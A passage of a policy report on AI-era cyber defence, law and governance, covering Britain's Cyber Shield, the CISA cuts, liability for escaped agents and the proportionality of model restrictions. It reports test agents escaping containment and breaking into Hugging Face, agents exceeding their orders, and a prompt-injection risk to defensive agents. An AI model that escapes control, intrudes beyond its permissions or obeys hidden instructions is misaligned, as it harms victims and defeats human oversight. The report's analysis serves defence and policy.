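
Backups should be funded first because they limit the damage even if nobody notices the intruder. The hospital has to keep one copy disconnected from its network because intruders look for backups, as the gang did at Harrow Freight.

*White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Project Lifeline 250, a White House effort that will give South Carolina hospitals free cybersecurity assistance. The project follows a scheme for Texas water companies and connects operators with industry support. Free advice is a sensible start, but someone still has to pay to fix the problems the advisers find.

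### Britain's Cyber Shield

In April 2026 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a £90 million package for cyber defence. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that he also asked AI companies to help build national defences that could automatically find and fix vulnerabilities. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, wants such a system running within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

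The NCSC published its plan for the system, called Cyber Shield, in July. "Red" AI agents would look for weaknesses in a network while "blue" agents defended it. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would share what they learned with the others. The news site Futurescot lists six capabilities that the NCSC thinks it needs:

- scanning British networks and web addresses to see what attackers can reach
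- blocking known malicious web domains across the country
- sharing warnings between organisations as attacks happen
- finding and reducing weaknesses with red and blue agents
- letting agents from separate organisations cooperate securely
- AI that owners can trust to make safe changes to live systems

Some of the scanning already exists, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC acknowledged that parts of the plan need significant research progress and gave no timetable. Small organisations would probably benefit most from the scanning, blocking and warnings, which require the least work from their staff.

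October's Budget gave Cyber Shield £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. It gave another £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across essential services and the wider economy. In *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, Stan (2026) notes that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be ready or how far they would act without human oversight.

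These sums can pay for research and trials but not for lasting protection. If the government divided the £35 million left after the companies' fund among 1,000 hospitals, councils and water companies, each would get a single payment of £35,000, not enough to employ a specialist for a year.

### The National Cyber Action Plan

The government launched its wider plan on 9 December. According to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026), the plan has more than 40 measures, and the Budget provides £194 million for cyber defence, including the money for Cyber Shield. Under the plan, the government promises businesses targeted support during significant incidents. It also asks every organisation to practise recovering from an attack and to join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which sends alerts about vulnerabilities.

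Most of the UK's National Cyber Action Plan is voluntary. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the government asks larger companies to buy cyber insurance, keep an incident-response firm on contract and require basic security certificates from their suppliers. In July, ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, asking them to sign a security pledge. Fewer than 15 of them, or at most 4 per cent, signed. If most companies with large budgets did not act on a direct request from ministers, a general appeal is unlikely to persuade small firms with no security staff.

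The plan also leaves out a June proposal by Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, to secure the "mid space", meaning the cloud, telecommunications and other technology that most organisations share. A small charity or clinic would benefit from such work without doing anything itself. Martin found no new duties in the plan for suppliers of this technology beyond those in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

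### When an AI agent causes the harm

Britain is also preparing for cases where AI agents act beyond their instructions and cause serious harm. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was working with the NCSC, AISI and the culture department to plan its response. The government wants to be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. Narayan described these as first steps and did not say who would lead a response or what powers they would have.

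For the first few hours, a hospital needs the same help disconnecting machines and keeping patients safe whether the intruder is a criminal's agent or one that has escaped from a test. After that, a test agent is easier to deal with, because its developer can stop it and has records of every system it touched. For example, OpenAI's records explained the Hugging Face break-in. One of the cheapest and most useful parts of a response plan would therefore be a list of people at each developer who can answer at any hour and have authority to shut an agent down.

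The plan would also need to cover cases where no developer can or will help stop the agent, for example because it runs on an open-weight model. Officials would then have to ask cloud and network companies to cut the agent off. They should agree the procedure in advance, since they may not know for days what kind of agent they are facing.

### More duties for a smaller CISA

American hospitals and utilities would normally turn to CISA for help. The agency has lost roughly a third of its staff through buyouts and budget cuts since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer by May 2026, and it was not among the agencies that first received Claude Mythos Preview.

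The administration has given conflicting signals about how many people CISA needs:

- **January 2026:** Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that "we have the staff that we need", as Cybersecurity Dive reported.
- **March:** His successor, Nick Andersen, planned about 300 hires for essential work.
- **June:** The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency probably needed around 2,800 people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*.

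The proposed 2027 budget would cut as much as $707 million and up to 766 full-time jobs from CISA. The 300 hires would replace fewer than half of them. The White House defends the cuts by accusing CISA of involvement in censorship, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

The June executive order gave CISA more work, including helping local governments and operators of essential services get security tools. The agency can still write rules quickly, as its patching directive showed, but helping thousands of hospitals install and use tools takes many more people.

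Lawmakers complained that little is known about how staff cuts have affected CISA's services. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to contact with information about threats. Some experts had doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts, so restoring the old staff numbers would not be enough. CISA began a yearlong review of its services in October, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The review would be most useful if it recorded how many small operators asked for help, how long they waited and whether they were safer afterwards.

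### A task force without the cyber agency

On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and Americans benefit, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

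The task force is also supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with operators of essential services, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA already has that job, but it has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts warn the task force could struggle to work with operators without CISA. CISA may be contributing out of public view, but a hospital manager still needs to know whether to call CISA or the task force.

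On 12 November, the task force discussed how operators could report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Legal protection costs the government little, and it matters to a hospital whose lawyers would otherwise advise against reporting. If the law lapsed, the task force would be asking operators to share more just as they lost that protection.

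### Europe's reliance on American models

The EU depends more on law and less on national services. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that it also relies too heavily on recovery after an attack. Organisations should supervise agents as they run and be able to suspend one whose behaviour changes. ENISA would lead closer coordination between national response teams and industry groups, which would share reports of strange agent behaviour.

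They also want Europe to spend more on defence. Under their approach, which they call "asymmetric resilience", Europe would invest in AI-driven defences, spare systems and fast recovery instead of trying to match American or Chinese attack abilities. Attackers would then gain less from a successful attack. This suits hospitals and water companies well, because spare systems and practised recovery also help with floods and power cuts.

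Their third concern is that Europe relies on American intelligence, cloud services and AI models. A European hospital that used Fable 5 to watch its network would have lost that protection during the US export-control order of June 2026.

Replacing an American model with a European one could make a hospital less safe. Suppose the American model catches 90 per cent of intrusions and the European one 70 per cent. If an order like June's removed the American model for 19 days a year, and attacks were spread evenly over the year, the hospital would still catch about 85 per cent of intrusions (0.9 × 346/365). With the European model as a backup, it would catch about 89 per cent. Europe therefore needs a working alternative more than a complete replacement, though attackers who waited for the American model to go offline would reduce the benefit.

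Britain has the same difficulty. The NCSC expects to build Cyber Shield with leading AI companies, most of which are American, even though a minister said of October's funding that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

### Which AI defences have results?

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three defensive uses of frontier AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The evidence for these uses varies greatly.

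| Use | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | British pilots dealt with 1,352 flaws in 18 departments | Measured, but without severity or repair times |
| Detecting intruders | Hugging Face's own agents noticed OpenAI's | One well-documented case |
| Stopping intruders without human approval | Plans such as Cyber Shield | A promise |
| Repairing live systems without human approval | The NCSC says this does not exist yet | A promise |

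NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the programme as building "agentic detection, analysis and response", so most of it falls in the areas with the weakest evidence. Narayan said the British pilots had also helped organisations detect advanced threats, but gave no figures. Mandiant's figures for 2025 do not show defenders catching intruders any sooner.

Governments could fill this gap with the cyber ranges they already use to test attacks. They could release an attacking agent into a simulated hospital, first without an AI defender and then with one, and measure how often the defender detected the attack, how long it took to stop it and how often it interrupted harmless work. Suppliers that wanted public money could then publish the same three figures for their products.

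### When the defender makes a mistake

Mistaken shutdowns are likely because real attacks are rare. Suppose an automated defender examines 10,000 suspicious events at Alder Valley in a year, and ten are real attacks. If it stops nine of the attacks and wrongly reacts to 1 per cent of the harmless events, about 100 of its 109 interventions are mistakes.

These mistakes may still be worthwhile. If each one disconnects an office laptop for an hour, the hospital loses 100 hours of work a year, far less than nine serious attacks would cost it. If the defender can disconnect a ventilator, one mistake could kill a patient. The amount of freedom should therefore depend on what the defender can break:

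| Action | Sensible rule |
|---|---|
| Block a known malicious web domain | Act at once and allow staff to reverse it |
| Disconnect an office laptop | Act at once and tell staff |
| Disconnect patient records | Ask a person, with a short time limit |
| Stop a pump or medical device | Always require a person on site |

If a person must approve urgent actions, there may again be nobody available at night. The shared monitoring service should therefore have someone on duty who can approve these actions and reach hospital staff.

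A national system could also repeat one mistake in many places. If 500 hospitals used the same defender and an update made it treat patient records as malware, all 500 could lose access to their records at once. Sending each update to a few hospitals first would limit the damage. Using two suppliers would also help, but only if their products did not depend on the same underlying model.

Defensive agents are also new targets. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite the security researcher Simon Willison, who warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to outside material and the ability to send information out. A defensive agent needs much the same combination, because it has to read suspicious emails and web pages, inspect internal systems and take action. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to ignore an intruder or hand over passwords.

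Such systems can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks despite rules against it. A safer design would have one agent read untrusted material and another act, choosing only from a short list of permitted actions. That would reduce the harm from a hidden instruction, but the first agent could still misread an attack.

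### Services, subsidies or legal duties

Central public services can help organisations that have no staff to run security products. Scanning systems from outside and blocking malicious domains cost little more for 5,000 organisations than for 500. But everyone then depends on one agency, and the cuts to CISA show how quickly a government can weaken such an agency.

Subsidies give the hospital more choice. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026), from the US think tank ITIF, proposes a single $500 million programme of matching credits for using frontier models to find and reduce vulnerabilities. Shared equally among 10,000 organisations, it would give each $50,000, about the price of one year's shared monitoring in the earlier example. But credits for models do not pay for analysts, and a matching scheme favours organisations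 that already have money to contribute.

Legal duties can persuade managers who have money but have neglected security. They work badly on organisations without money or staff, which may buy the cheapest product that satisfies an inspector. Governments should therefore place the strictest duties on suppliers that serve many small organisations, and phase in duties on the smallest operators as funding reaches them.

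The funding also has to continue. A one-off grant could give Alder Valley excellent backups in 2027, but the hospital would still need someone to test them in 2029.

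## What can criminal law and international agreements do?

Anyone who uses an AI agent to break into a computer commits the same crime as someone who types the commands. The law is much less clear when an agent breaks in without being told to, and it has little force against attackers whose government shelters or employs them. International agreements can help police forces cooperate faster and discourage attacks on hospitals, but they are unlikely to stop states from using AI in their own cyber operations.

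### The person who launches the agent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information or commit fraud, and knowingly sending code to cause damage. A separate clause covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage.

Suppose a gang tells an agent to obtain Harrow Freight's payroll records. The gang intends to get in without permission, even if it doesn't know which flaw the agent will use. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites a 1991 precedent in which a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

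A ruling from August 2026 seems to weaken any argument by the gang that the agent, rather than a person, got into Harrow's server. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant acts for users on Amazon's website. The appeals court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and found that its users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges were ruling only on a preliminary injunction and limited their reasoning to the facts before them. Still, the ruling suggests that a gang is responsible for what its agents do. It also gives toolmakers a possible defence when their customers use the tools to hack.

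In section 4 of his 2 June order, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The order names the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new crime, so its effect depends on how many investigators and prosecutors the Justice Department assigns to these cases.

### When nobody ordered the break-in

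Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI committed a crime when its test agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as it now stands. Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and the company had tried to contain them.

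Ohm's comparison leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. Corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but an AI agent has no intent in the usual legal sense.

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use the clause on reckless damage, because OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and left them a link to the outside. But that clause still requires the access itself to be intentional, so the argument depends on a generous reading of the law.

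Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents a developer can no longer say it didn't know. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 tests, each with a 0.1 per cent chance that an agent escapes and attacks someone. The developer can be more than 99 per cent sure at least one attack will happen, without knowing which test will cause it or who the victim will be. A court would have to decide whether that counts as knowing about the break-in or as carelessness on a large scale.

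British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and a developer whose agent escapes doesn't have that intent.

No court had ruled on the CFAA and AI-caused intrusions by August, so the table gives judgements about who would answer in five situations.

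| Situation | Who probably answers | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|
| A gang sends an agent into Harrow's network | The gang | Can police find and arrest it? |
| The agent also breaks into Harrow's bank | Probably the gang | Does its intent cover a victim it never chose? |
| Harrow hires a tester, whose agent strays into a supplier's network | The tester, in a civil suit | Did the tester take reasonable precautions? |
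| A developer's agent escapes from a test | The developer, in a civil suit | Could repeated escapes make it a crime? |
| Criminals use a free scaffold | The criminals | Did its author knowingly help them? |

Civil suits against developers are easier to bring than criminal cases because negligence requires no criminal intent. A plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and more frequent incidents would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains.

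OpenAI already faces several legal actions. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company in August, and Delaware's Department of Justice has also subpoenaed it, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. A civil suit in September asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI called the suit meritless.

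California went further on 16 November, suing OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. California wants fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, a negligible amount for the company. An order to change how it tests models would affect it much more.

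Lawmakers could also make it a crime to recklessly release a dangerous agent. That would close the gap in both countries, but it could apply to public testers such as AISI, whose agents acted against real organisations in July. If staff risked prison for an honest mistake, they might stop running the realistic tests that governments need. A better offence would cover only people who knew that their containment had failed and carried on, or who hid an agent's escape from its victims.

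### Attackers beyond the reach of the police

Criminal law works when the attacker's country cooperates. Police arrested Connor Moucka in Canada within months of his first attacks on US companies, and he has pleaded guilty in the United States to hacking and extortion, according to the Justice Department. Criminal law is much weaker when the attacker's country does not cooperate. The Justice Department's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* lists charges from 2024 against four Iranians over a long campaign against US companies. Such charges make the evidence public and foreign travel risky for the accused, but Iran is unlikely to extradite them.

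Prosecutors sometimes have nobody to charge. When Tech Brew (2026) described the AI-assisted attack on Mexican government agencies in February, nobody had attributed it to any person, group or country.

Automation also changes what an arrest achieves. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that one hacker allegedly used agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites for an estimated $5,000, or less than $50 each. Arresting a skilled intruder used to deprive criminals of a scarce skill, but a successor can now rent much of that skill. But cheap agents also attract beginners, who make mistakes and often live where the police can reach them, so the threat of prison should deter them more than it deters gangs in safe havens or spies following orders.

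Threatening to retaliate against a hostile state with a cyberattack also works badly. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten a rival helps the rival patch the flaw the weapon relies on. Governments have more credible threats outside cyberspace, such as sanctions.

### The UN convention and the UN norms

An AI agent can pass through servers in several countries in an afternoon, while one country's formal request for evidence from another can take months. The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to shorten that delay. It lists offences that members must criminalise, sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence, and creates a 24-hour cooperation network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. Police could use the network to ask another country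 to preserve a server's records before the attacker deletes them.

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, but it takes effect only on the ninetieth day after the fortieth state ratifies it, as the United Nations explains. VietnamPlus reported that 75 states had signed by spring 2026, but Viet Nam News reported that Vietnam was only the third to ratify, in April. Even if the fortieth ratification came on the last day of 2026, the convention would not apply until 31 March 2027. Until it takes effect, police have to rely on older agreements, mainly the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001.

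According to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, critics object that the convention lets each country, including those with a record of human rights abuses, decide how to protect human rights. A government could, for example, use a hacking inquiry as a pretext to request a journalist's messages. Other states should be ready to refuse such requests. The convention also can't make a government investigate hackers who work for it.

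Attacks by states fall under a separate set of 11 voluntary UN norms, which a group of government experts agreed on in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's essential services, attack each other's emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber activity. They should also help a country that asks for assistance during an attack. The norms apply whether a person or an AI agent does the hacking. But when an American company's test agent breaks into an Australian government system, the US government probably has not "knowingly" allowed it, so Australia's best claim is for prompt help from the US.

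In the Paris Peace Forum report *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) credit two decades of cyber diplomacy with building trust and establishing that international law applies online, but they also describe slow progress and poor enforcement. They recommend adapting existing cyber rules before writing new ones for AI. That is good advice for attacks in which criminals or states use AI as a tool. It fits less well when AI agents attack without a human directing them to, a problem that became prominent more than a year after the report.

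Britain wants a new agreement that would directly address loss of control of AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the talks would involve the main cyber powers. But the group works by consensus and cannot enforce its promises, and the compact has no agreed terms yet.

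### Promises that others can check

A ban on AI attack tools would rest almost entirely on trust, because compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but an AI model fits on a few disks, and nobody can count the copies. The same model can also find software flaws for either repair or attack. States would refuse to let inspectors examine their stocks of exploits, because the inspectors would learn how to use them.

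Promises about what states do to others are easier to check, because victims keep evidence.

| Promise | What other countries could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build attacking agents | Almost nothing | States can hide them or call them defensive |
| To share incident data | Whether reports arrive, and whether they match victims' accounts | States will leave out their own operations |
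| To help stop a runaway agent | Whether officials answer test calls and real ones | An answer may come too late |
| To spare hospitals | Hospitals' records and investigators' findings | Attackers can hide behind criminals |

Suppose a state secretly breaks its promise and attacks ten hospitals, and investigators have a 30 per cent chance of tracing each attack to it. They would have about a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That chance is lower if the state uses the same well-hidden group every time. Exposure must also have consequences, so the other members should agree on sanctions before the first violation.

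The Manchester Compact would be most useful if it made "disclosure of incidents" a duty of this kind, with a deadline and a common form. The broader principle that humans must keep control is worth stating, but no government will admit to breaking it.

### Governments want the same tools

The governments negotiating these rules also want AI for their own operations. In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that allow their AI to run on classified systems. According to reports in June, Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes both developments and predicts that private firms will follow.

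On 12 August, Trump allowed vetted American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf, under The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). A company proposes an operation, which may use threat information from its clients. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review the plan and approve it in writing. They cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force under international law. If the company hits an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report it. Officials can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

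Supporters of operations to disrupt attackers have a strong argument where arrests are impossible. A gang in a safe haven may never face trial, but an operation can shut down its servers and perhaps recover its victims' data. Private firms have skilled staff and see many attacks first. Rivals also appear to be using AI in their attacks. Taiwan announced in August that it had suffered an AI-assisted attack. It suspected groups linked to China. If only hostile states use AI agents, the United States and its allies will have fewer ways to interrupt those states' attacks.

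Bahrami and colleagues claim that AI could turn cyberattacks into strategic weapons. In past wars, defenders usually repaired the damage from cyberattacks quickly. If AI agents disabled 15 substations a day while engineers restored 12, the number out of service would grow by three a day. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has shown that agents can sustain that pace against defended networks. Two of the five writers work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive agents.

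Critics worry most about hitting the wrong target. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not a government unit unless clear intelligence shows that it is. If 100 groups attacked Americans, 20 of them were government units, and intelligence agencies could prove it for only ten, the programme would treat the other 90 as criminals, including ten government units. An American company could then attack a Russian or Chinese agency without knowing it, and that agency's government might regard the attack as an act of the United States.

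It would have good legal grounds. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law treats the conduct of a state's own agencies as the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried it out. Outsiders' conduct also counts as the state's if the state had effective control over it, and written approval and close supervision would probably meet that test. The United States could hardly blame the company or its software.

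AI agents add the risk that an operation will go beyond its orders. The memorandum does not rule out their use, so the article in Just Security proposes eight safeguards, including testing in realistic cyber ranges, live monitoring, a way to shut agents down, tamper-proof records, a narrower list of targets and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These are reasonable conditions for any state that uses agents. A $1 million bond is no substitute for them, because a mistaken attack on a foreign hospital could cost far more.

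### How much human control is enough?

Many governments and campaigners say that people must keep "meaningful" control over autonomous weapons. Nayak and colleagues turn that phrase into a score between 0 and 1:

**control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit**

Override is the ability to stop the system, time is how long people have to step in, and audit is how well others can review its actions afterwards. The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian, from 0.875 when that chance is 85 per cent to 0.98 for a target that is certainly civilian, such as a hospital. Stuxnet, the worm that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, scores 0.44, and none of the 11 past operations examined passes.

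The researchers chose the weights and the pass mark themselves, so the exact scores prove little. A system can also score well overall despite a serious fault. With perfect marks elsewhere and only 0.60 for override, it would score 0.88 and pass the lower mark, although its operators might be unable to stop it. Nayak and colleagues therefore want each part checked separately. For cyber operations, a reliable way to stop the agent should be required, however well the system scores on other parts.

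### Civilians who send agents to war

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from deliberate attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, direct participation depends on whether a civilian's act caused harm in one step or was an integral part of a specific joint operation. Making weapons does not qualify, even if the war effort depends on it.

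*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) applies this test to three volunteer hackers. The first uses a chatbot to write an attack script and launches it. The second runs an agent but approves every action. Both take a direct part in hostilities and can lose their protection. The third gives a team of agents a broad goal and leaves them unsupervised. Because the agents choose how to cause the harm, with no other person involved, the test treats the third volunteer more like someone who makes weapons. This volunteer therefore keeps more protection than the other two by delegating more decisions.

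One could object that the guidance counts laying a landmine as direct participation, even though the mine can kill long after the person who laid it has left. Saito and colleagues reply that the person laying a mine decides in advance what it will do. On that reasoning, telling an agent to "disable this radar station" is closer to laying a mine than telling it to "weaken the enemy's army". They want records of how precisely a person specified the goal. Current AI governance tools don't keep such records, which would also help criminal courts establish what a hacker intended. But a broader test of direct participation would expose more civilians to lawful attack, and it is hard to say when someone stops taking part if their agent keeps running for weeks.

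Ukraine's volunteer IT Army gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, and it has attacked Russian banks and online pharmacies as well as targets closer to the military. The Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers in 2023 but cannot enforce them. Governments that recruit volunteers have more influence over them, because they often supply the targets and the tools. These governments could refuse to give volunteers AI agents that choose their own targets.

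## How can one judge whether a measure is proportionate?

A measure is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and does more good than harm. Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use versions of this test when a government limits people's rights. Whether a restriction on an AI model is proportionate depends heavily on how much harm attackers could still do with other tools. That potential harm tends to grow, so a restriction that makes sense at first may do more harm than good a few months later.

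### Four questions for the evidence

| Part of the test | Question about a restricted model | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Which attacks should the restriction prevent? | Known cases and official forecasts, but no systematic count |
| Suitability | Would attackers lose something they cannot easily replace? | Trials with human participants, tests of rival models |
| Necessity | Could a milder measure prevent about as much harm? | Results from safeguards and vetted access, but few direct comparisons |
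| Balance | Do the prevented losses outweigh the burdens? | Risk models and refusal tests, both rough |

Nobody can answer the other questions unless the measure has a specific aim. Almost any measure could be justified as "making AI safe". An aim such as "stopping gangs from turning a patch into an exploit within a day" is more useful because it specifies the attackers, the step they need help with and a result that investigators can check. The US framework for testing models is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge it in this way.

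*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the US think tank CSIS, helps in judging suitability. It treats a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The gang that attacked Harrow Freight was constrained by the need to build the exploit, not by the need to collect staff names.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose criminals use a new model to cause $100 million of harm a month (A). If the government withdraws the model, the criminals will switch to other tools and still cause a share (s) of that harm. Defenders use the model too, and open access to it prevents $80 million of losses a month (B). Without it, they fall back on older tools and lose a share (e) of that benefit.

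**net gain = A(1 − s) − Be**

If s is 0.6 and e is 0.4, the restriction prevents $40 million of harm a month and costs defenders $32 million, for a net gain of $8 million. If s is 0.7, it prevents only $30 million of harm, for a net loss of $2 million. The restriction breaks even at s = 1 − Be/A, which is 0.68 in this example. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest change in attackers' alternatives can turn a net gain into a net loss.

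The same formula can compare a full suspension with a milder measure, such as vetted access. Assume that vetted access stops three-quarters of the harm that a full suspension would stop, and that defenders lose a tenth of their benefit.

| Measure, with s at 0.6 | Harm prevented | Defence lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | $40 million | $32 million | $8 million |
| Vetted access | $30 million | $8 million | $22 million |

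On a strict reading, the suspension passes the necessity test because vetted access prevents less harm. But preventing the extra $10 million in harm costs defenders $24 million, so the suspension looks poor once officials weigh benefits against burdens. Vetted access also remains worthwhile at higher values of s, up to about 0.89.

The formula doesn't account for attackers who keep using the restricted model through stolen accounts. It also treats harm as a constant monthly amount, although one rare disaster could do more harm than years of ordinary crime.

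### Why a restriction needs an end date

Attackers get better alternatives as open-weight models catch up with closed ones and better scaffolds spread. Safeguards also vary between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two leading models held in tests, while testers broke those of two others for under $300 each.

If s starts at 0.60 and rises by two percentage points a month, the suspension in the example pays off for four months and then loses money.

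| Month | s | Net gain that month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | $8 million | $8 million |
| 3 | 0.64 | $4 million | $18 million |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0 | $20 million |
| 7 | 0.72 | −$4 million | $14 million |
| 9 | 0.76 | −$8 million | 0 |

By the end of the ninth month, the losses have cancelled out the gains from the suspension. A review in month four or five would have kept most of the benefit.

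The speed of progress is a reason for short intervals between reviews. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so an annual review would rely on badly outdated tests.

An expiry date is stronger than a review date, because the restriction ends unless officials make a fresh case for it. Some events should also trigger an earlier review:

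- A model that anyone can use matches the restricted one in the same scaffold and with the same token budget.
- The developer offers a safeguard that blocks the dangerous use and leaves more of the defensive use alone.
- Defenders report that the restriction has delayed urgent repairs.
- Investigators find attackers using the restricted model anyway.

Reviews can also lead to tighter rules. If other developers strengthened their safeguards, s would fall, and a restriction that was no longer worthwhile could become worthwhile again.

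### Measuring uplift with people

Controlled trials give the most direct evidence of what a model adds. Researchers give one group access to AI, withhold it from a similar group and compare the results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried hacking challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

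The AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most at the start, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the attack.

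Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but there may still have been an effect. In a trial with 40 people per group and a completion rate of around half, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 18 percentage points about one time in ten. Detecting smaller effects takes many more participants.

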